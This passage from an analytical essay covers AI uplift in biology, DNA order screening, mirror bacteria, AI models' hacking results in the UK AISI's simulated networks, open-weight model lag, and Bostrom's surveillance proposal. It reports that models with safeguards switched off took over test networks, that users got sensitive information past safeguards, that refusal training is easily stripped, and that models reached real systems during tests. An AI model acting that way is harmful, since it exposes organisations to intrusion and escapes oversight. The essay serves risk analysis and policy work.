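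The partial results slightly favour AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that success at a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

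*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models. Many people had attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. The reanalysis found that the models had also often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. This greatly weakens the trial as evidence about current AI, because it tested only one generation of models, which is now more than a year old.

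AI was already helping a great deal with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better working alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written problems and 47 on the programming ones, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

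Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. This is consistent with the trial, because someone can have a sound plan and still fail to carry it out.

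The newest models are uneven at planning experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI can plan a common kind of genetic experiment from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra passed 27 per cent of the tasks that required a complete protocol, and it still failed 14 of those 50 tasks when given ten attempts at each. It seldom lacked basic knowledge, and an experienced biologist would have caught most of its errors with routine checks. A novice might miss them, so for now the models are most useful to people who already know some biology. Nobody has properly tested how much AI helps such people in the laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, but says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

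As a rough guide, if AI made 1.42 times as many people capable, which is the trial's pooled estimate, monitors would have to cut the share of attempts they miss by about 30 per cent to keep the danger constant. At the upper limit of 2.62, the cut would have to be about 62 per cent. Good police work might achieve either reduction. Monitoring would be harder if AI let patient amateurs do what now takes years of training, because amateurs outnumber trained biologists many times over. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that lack of experience is already a weaker barrier than officials assume, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Aum's failure is evidence against their view, although the cult had no AI tutor.

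### Checking orders for DNA

If skill can't be kept scarce, governments can try to control something the work requires, such as synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous microbes or toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports any order it can't explain. This lets a few suppliers watch large numbers of buyers, much as IAEA inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants.

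Gene synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily for years. Members of their main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity by its own estimate. Because this is a share of capacity, many small firms could be outside the consortium. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target of more than 80 per cent of *companies* screening both orders and customers by 2030, and another of 90 per cent of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

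The United States issued its first binding rule on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The software's operators must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will test the system with mock attacks, whereas earlier rules relied on companies to attest to their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the policy can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

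The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so most American screening is still voluntary in December 2026. Even then it will not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A later president can revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. Major American manufacturers have endorsed rules for the whole market, partly because careful firms are now at a cost disadvantage.

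Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to sell to American customers. That would extend screening worldwide faster than the talks in Geneva. But a company can ignore the rules if it doesn't need American customers, or stops needing them.

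### DNA machines on the bench

Benchtop synthesisers weaken this arrangement because they let a laboratory make its own DNA. No outside company receives an order, so the sequence goes unscreened unless the machine has built-in checks. This is like replacing a few large enrichment plants with many small ones.

The new American policy deals with this better than its predecessor did. Covered machines must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. But the policy applies to new machines, and it only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall's concern about the many machines that laboratories already own.

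Regulators have an advantage here that they lacked with centrifuges, because they can require makers to build monitoring into the product before anyone buys it. That advantage shrinks with every machine sold without monitoring before the requirement takes effect. It would also shrink if foreign manufacturers sold machines without the checks, or if the machines became easy to build. Delay is therefore unusually harmful, and this policy came out 15 months after the president's deadline.

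Gronvall does not expect screening to stop every attempt. She calls it one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention with early detection, tracing an attack to its source, and response.

### Mirror life

Scientists have tried to prevent the dangers of mirror life by stopping before the technology exists. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and almost all life on Earth uses the same form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules largely by their shape.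 Natural predators might not control the bacteria either, so a release could be irreversible.

The group thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. It asked researchers not to pursue them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some signatories had wanted to make mirror cells themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards that goal. The group did not ask for a ban on single mirror-image molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

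Institutions have since moved towards the same position without making it binding. Participants at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year. The Biological Weapons Convention would already forbid making a mirror organism as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity.

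Mirror bacteria are an encouraging case partly because they are easy to restrict. Mirror molecules could yield any large profit that the bacteria could, and more safely, and no army has an obvious use for a weapon that could destroy its own country's crops. Few laboratories could attempt the work, and most of those need public grants. A few funders and journal editors can therefore do nearly all the monitoring, as they did during the long taboo on geoengineering research.

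Efforts to prevent the creation of a mirror cell may not work for long. Scientists disagree about how close to a complete mirror cell research should get, and some of the components have legitimate uses. Meanwhile, other researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. If they succeed, making a mirror cell would require much less new invention, and many more laboratories would be able to try.

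## Hacking by AI models and how long limits on access last

Researchers still disagree about how far AI can turn a novice into a working biologist. Hacking is easier to judge because a model can carry out a whole attack at a computer while testers record how far it gets. Britain's AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in chats and later by simulating whole attacks. Its 2026 results show destructive capacity growing within months.

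### Two simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed half the steps on average.

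GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. It also beat a second network that the first version had failed to beat, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

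AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak path planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The median cost therefore fell by about three-fifths between the two models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

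The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, used no cloud services and lacked the latest security updates. A real company's security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder. However, a larger budget or a skilled human directing the model might have improved the results. The test shows that the cost of expert labour no longer protects a carefully configured network that nobody is watching, though it doesn't show that $168 would be enough to break into a well-guarded bank.

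AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can reliably complete, measured in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI took about that long to build Zero Energy, so a test can be out of date soon after it is finished.

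### How companies limit access

When a company limits access rather than training, it still builds the dangerous model but controls who can use it and for what. The strictest limit is to withhold the model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It first gave the model to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, and announced a cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, alongside it. The case for such a release is that people who maintain important systems can find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

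Choosing the first users is difficult. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the National Security Agency and the US Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating, so access to a tool with military uses depended partly on a private company's decisions. OpenAI was also offering governments a competing product.

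A single company's restraint also works only until a rival catches up. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests within weeks, which Developments Today took as a sign that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, disagrees because some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models. It says the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably kept some hacking abilities, but not all, scarce for longer than the first comparisons implied.

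OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical". OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Once a model is on general release, the company has to rely on controlling how it is used. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that look for misuse, and ban offending accounts. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can change the safeguard for every customer at once or withdraw the model.

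Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says some attackers get around these controls by buying access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Controls on customers also do not cover a company's own experiments. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

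### After the download

A provider can monitor a model's use only when the model runs on the provider's computers, which then receive every request. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer can't inspect requests to a privately run copy, ban the person using it or recall it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after the model is downloaded, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that people with the parameters can often easily reverse it. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. One of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier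 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Regulators can require built-in checks on benchtop DNA machines, but users can remove the checks built into a downloadable model.

Even when providers monitor their models very well, the share of attackers they miss can rise sharply if a few switch to downloaded models. Suppose providers catch 99 per cent of the attackers who use their models, and then a tenth of all attackers move to a downloaded one. The share missed rises from 1 per cent to almost 11 per cent. Perfect monitoring by the providers would only lower it to 10 per cent.

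Lower prices give attackers another reason to switch to open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Honest users benefit from the low price too, and they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and study it in ways that a closed model doesn't allow. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on this. Banning the publication of parameters would mean losing these benefits, but a government that permits publication can't undo it later.

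No developer can keep an ability restricted if another publishes a model that has it. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Several companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, now publish models capable enough to make this a practical problem.

### Six or seven months

Limits on access to the best closed models delay the spread of their hacking abilities by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this lag for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used an index that combines scores from many hacking tests, including newer ones on which the best models are not yet close to full marks. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, and the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

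AISI based its July estimate on a direct comparison of models across 70 short tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) made a similar comparison on three new networks with stronger security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability instead of hacking.

| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
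|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The estimates cover different models and tests, so the differences between them do not show a trend. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and thinks it has broadly held since July.

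All of these figures describe past progress. In July AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. In August TechInformed reported that an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed The Last Ones, about four months after Mythos Preview first did. Kimi K3 was much less reliable, though. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

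If the six-to-seven-month lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, then by March or April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy. With a four-month lag, this would happen by January. Kimi K3.1 Pro has not completed AISI's hardest network, which is consistent with either date.

The lag delays each new ability but doesn't limit how far abilities eventually spread. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can, while both keep improving. A large open-weight model may still need powerful rented computers, so a cloud company has some chance of noticing misuse. That chance may not last much longer than the lag, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics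 card matched the best models within a year.

### The PHP flaws

Defenders can use the delay to repair software. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

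By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That was a good result for such widely used software, but it covers only five days, and an intruder can stay hidden for longer. PHP also had maintainers who could respond at once, and some of its largest users were able to restrict their sites.

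It is unclear how much the limits on access contributed to this outcome. Once word of the flaws leaked, attackers no longer had to discover them, so the defenders' lead in finding flaws mattered less than how fast sites installed the fixes.

The flaws were among several that came to light that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions reports that emergency responders were strained, and interprets the strain as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

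### Repair against attack

After a flaw is found, maintainers have to write and test a fix, and then every user has to install it. AI has greatly sped up the early stages. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Installation is slower, because a hospital or factory may not be able to interrupt its work.

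A published fix can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone could download that model, so limiting access to stronger models gave no protection against these attacks. Delivering the fixes sooner after publishing them would have helped.

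A hypothetical example shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers can download an equally capable one, and every three months they repair half of the remaining flaws it can find. A quarter of the flaws are left when attackers catch up. A seven-month head start would leave a fifth, while repairing twice as fast over the original six months would leave a sixteenth. The next model may then find flaws that this one missed, and defenders would again have to repair them before attackers catch up.

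The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an automated attempt fails, but a defender's mistake could shut down the system they are protecting. Funding may narrow the gap for organisations that can't afford good security. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a programme of subsidised tools and training that runs for six months, about as long as the lag.

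The evidence on actual attacks is mixed. In early November British officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and partly blamed cheap open-weight models. Both can be true, since attackers may be using AI for more of their work without yet breaking into many more systems. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. Defenders already understood the flaws that exposed many of the victims, so a longer delay before the next model becomes downloadable would not by itself have protected them.

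Software defenders have one advantage that police and inspectors lack. A fix works against every attacker who relies on the flaw it repairs, and it can be copied to other machines at almost no cost. This makes hacking easier to withstand than a weapon for which no fix exists. This protection is much weaker where owners cannot update old equipment or no longer have a supplier to write the fix.

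## Monitoring everyone

If anyone could build a weapon, and nothing could block it the way a software patch blocks hacking, police would have to stop every attacker before the attack. Bostrom sketches a system that could do this, the High-tech Panopticon. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

### How the Panopticon would work

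Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. It has cameras and microphones that point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who carry on after repeated warnings. Wearers can take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

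Bostrom adds some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them, while AI programs and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see each suspicious clip, anonymized, and it goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags.

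Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He says he gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government could use it. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis supplies one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. It also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, which excludes most of what a government might do with the cameras. He would start with background checks at certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers. Many readers still think he advocates the Panopticon, with some reason, because he also writes that perhaps only fundamental change can protect civilisation against dangerous inventions in general.

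### What it would cost

According to Bostrom, governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world output if the annual cost fell to about $140 a person. For today's 8.3 billion people, that would be about $1.16 trillion a year, or about 0.97 per cent of 2026 world output, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, output exceeds $200 trillion and the share is below 0.6 per cent.

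The claim therefore holds today on both measures, though only just on the first. When he published it in 2019, it held only on the second, because output at market rates was then about $88 trillion and the cost would have been 1.2 per cent of that. If the $140 is in 2019 dollars, inflation has since raised it to about $180, and the cost is again above 1 per cent of output at market rates.

The $140 is an assumption, though, and he gives no breakdown. It allows 38 cents a day for the tag, the connection, the computing and the staff. The staff bill depends on how often the software refers footage to an officer. If it made one referral per person a year and each took ten minutes to review, the stations would need about 770,000 full-time officers. At one referral per person a week, they would need 40 million, and paying each officer $14,000 a year, close to average world output per head, would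 use nearly half the budget.

He also thinks the system would probably save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. European Union governments spend about 1.7 per cent of output on police, courts, prisons and fire services, so the Panopticon would have to cut those budgets by more than half for those savings alone to cover its cost. The saving is more plausible if the harm that crime does to victims is also counted.

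### False alarms

Suppose the system watches 8 billion people and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of them each year, while 100 people are each working on a real plot. It would flag 80,000 innocent people a year, or 800 for each plot. Even that would be a remarkably low error rate, about one mistake per 580 million waking hours of footage.

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio matches another extreme measure he mentions, imprisoning anyone whom unreliable indicators give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the example, a flagged person has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of being a plotter. The error rate would have to fall to one in 800,000 to reduce the ratio to a hundred innocent people per plotter.

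The ratio also depends on how common plots are. The earlier illustration, where all eight billion people could build the weapon, had 800 attempts a year. With that many plots, an error rate of one in 100,000 gives 100 innocents per plot. With one plot a year, it gives 80,000. A terrified public might accept this accuracy in the worst years, but it would look much worse once the danger had receded, when the public would also be less frightened.

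How the system treats the people it flags matters at least as much as their number. In the Panopticon, most would be asked a question through the tag. Eighty thousand mistaken questions a year is about ten in a city of a million people, far fewer than the drivers whom police stop there for no good reason. Imprisoning that many people by mistake would be a grave injustice, so the figure is a strong objection to preventive detention but only a weak one to the system he describes.

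Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the software harder to trigger, but it would then miss more plots. If all eight billion people could build the weapon, monitors would have to miss no more than one attempt in 80,000 under the earlier assumptions. There is no evidence that any classifier comes near both limits at once. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is far more common among hospital patients than such plots would be in the population, but it has still proved hard to predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in its maker's tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Today's AI is much more capable than that tool, but plotters, unlike sepsis, would try to avoid detection.

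A second AI model could check every flag before an officer saw it. If it cleared 99 of every 100 innocent people, only 800 would be left, or eight for each plot. That works only if the two models make different mistakes, because the second check adds little if both misread the same welding job. The second model would also clear some real plotters. If it cleared one in a hundred, the system would miss 800 times as many attempts as the limit allows. AI review can greatly reduce the staff needed and the number of people frightened, but it can't help when the footage doesn't show whether someone is planning an attack.

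### What the cameras would see

Bostrom notes that how well surveillance works depends on how long preparations for an attack take, how visible they are and whether they differ from activities that society wants to permit. In his easy-nukes scenario, cameras would record someone putting a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, but the work might take minutes and could look like a household repair.

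Making a pathogen would take longer, which would give officers more time. But the Soviet Union's weapons institutes also did real vaccine work, and footage of vaccine research can look much like footage of weapons research. To tell them apart, the monitors would need to know what was in the flask and what the scientist planned to do with it.

He points out that a camera that can see a hacker's keyboard and screen makes encryption useless. This is true when a person does the hacking, but GPT-6.2 Astra captured AISI's hardest network in about 15 hours without human help. If someone instructed an AI to carry out such an attack, a tag would record them typing the instruction but not what the AI did next. The authorities would have to monitor computers as well as people to follow the rest of the attack.

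The 2015 Germanwings crash shows both the strength and weakness of such a system. Prosecutors found that in the days before the crash, the co-pilot had searched online for ways to commit suicide and for information about cockpit doors. Freedom tags would have recorded these searches, along with many similar ones by people who meant no harm. Once he had locked the captain out, officers would have had about ten minutes to act and no way to reach the controls.

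### Why he adds global governance

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave all the others exposed. Even if the country refused because its constitution protects privacy, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. Domestic surveillance also does nothing to restrain governments. Stronger control at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

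He therefore adds global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. This could come from a world government or from a superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. He says the superpower would in theory be sufficient, however unattractive it might be otherwise. In 2006 he had introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine, as long as it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

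The historian Michael Bess takes a similar position, based on present dangers. He argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI threaten the whole planet, and that only global strategies and institutions can deal with them. The Cold War supports this view. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet together they spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms and never gave them up. The ozone treaty is evidence against it, because countries phased out most of the harmful chemicals without a world government. But substitutes were available at a reasonable price, and no country's security depended on keeping the chemicals.

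### Building it in advance

It might be too late to start building a worldwide monitoring system once the danger was known. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or even hours to act, while the system would take many years to build. Negotiation would take longer still. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time it is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

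He therefore considers building the system beforehand and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that this might make oppression more likely and calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a panicked or malicious government took office.

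To limit this danger, he proposes "structured transparency". The system would run only with the permission of several independent bodies, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. These safeguards can conflict with the need for speed. If there were seven bodies and all had to agree, one doubtful or bribed body could block the system during an attack. If four were enough, anyone who controlled four could turn it on for other purposes.

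Nobody would know how well a dormant monitoring system worked. Its designers could test it with mock plots, but they could measure false alarms only by switching it on for a large number of ordinary people. If the first sign of a new weapon were its use, a dormant system would also miss that attack.

The value of a standby system depends on two risks that nobody can measure. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-500 chance that such a weapon appears, and that the system would then prevent disaster half the time. That would cut the yearly risk of disaster by one in 1,000. If lasting tyranny would be as bad as the disaster, the system does more good than harm only if the yearly chance of someone using it to impose such a tyranny is below one in 1,000. The chance must stay that low under every government that inherits the system.

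The American phone-records programme is a small real-world precedent for monitoring everyone. From 2006 a court let the National Security Agency collect records of most domestic calls, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers they had specific grounds to suspect. In 2009 the agency admitted that it had been checking new records every day against a list of thousands of numbers, most of which did not meet that standard. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

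That history gives some support to each side. The rules on access failed within three years, but a democracy dismantled the programme. Doing so required a leak, a free press and a country beyond American reach that was willing to shelter Snowden, and a leaker would have no such refuge under a world government that ran a Panopticon.

Bostrom answers that a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project in a crisis. Panicked legislation is a real concern, since Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, only 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. But he concedes in a note that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire others to build copies without its safeguards.

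### A world authority with no rival

A permanent world authority would be more dangerous than a national one because nothing outside it could correct its mistakes. Bostrom himself warns that political progress might end if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, since the regime could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not escape them by moving to another country. It also argues that voters would probably know even less about a world government's policies than they do about their own government's.

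The economist Bryan Caplan has described how a world tyranny could become stable. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) notes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. The Nazis lost a war, while the weak point for Stalin's and Mao's regimes was succession, because the new leaders abandoned much of what they had inherited. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state lasts only if it keeps finding new leaders who believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries to fall behind.

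Heninger doubts that a police state would outlast ordinary regulation, because even the Soviet elite stopped believing in theirs. But Soviet officials could compare their shops with those in the West, while officials in a world state would have no outside society to compare with their own.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers are guesswork, but the gap between them reflects how much his fear depends on political unification. He warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could make a greater one more likely.

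His history covers very few regimes, and some cases don't fit. Outside influence evidently does not always demoralise an heir. North Korea has handed power from father to son twice with a far richer rival on its border, and its present leader reportedly went to school in Switzerland. The absence of strong rivals does not guarantee stability either. The Qin dynasty conquered all the competing Chinese states by 221 BC, ruled harshly, and collapsed through revolt within about 15 years. However, the Qin could not watch every household. A world state with the Panopticon would have no foreign rivals and could also detect a revolt before it began, so the two measures Bostrom considers are more dangerous together than either is alone.

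It is also uncertain whether such a state would be good at preventing disasters. A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which contains Caplan's chapter, cites his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. The Soviet cover-up of the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk fits the claim about foresight, because a government that punishes people for bad news will hear of dangers late.

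The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. To prevent disasters for centuries, it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back any technology that might strengthen its opponents. He thinks at least 15 per cent of people might resist it, and killing that many would itself meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. The state would also want dangerous weapons of its own, and Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone who tried to break out.

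Tabarrok adds that a government able to solve a problem won't necessarily want to. Economists have long regarded farm subsidies as wasteful, yet almost every country pays them, because a small group gains a lot and everybody else loses a little. A world state could spread such costs over billions of people. This is his best argument, since it doesn't require a tyrant. An authority set up to prevent mass destruction might drift into serving whoever lobbied it hardest, and its inspectors would be the first to lose their funding after fifty years without an incident.

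Caplan's prediction of mass killing is weaker. A state that detected every conspiracy at its start would have less need to kill opponents, and might control them with warnings and fines. People could live under such a regime for a very long time, which is what Caplan fears.

### Whether repression defeats itself

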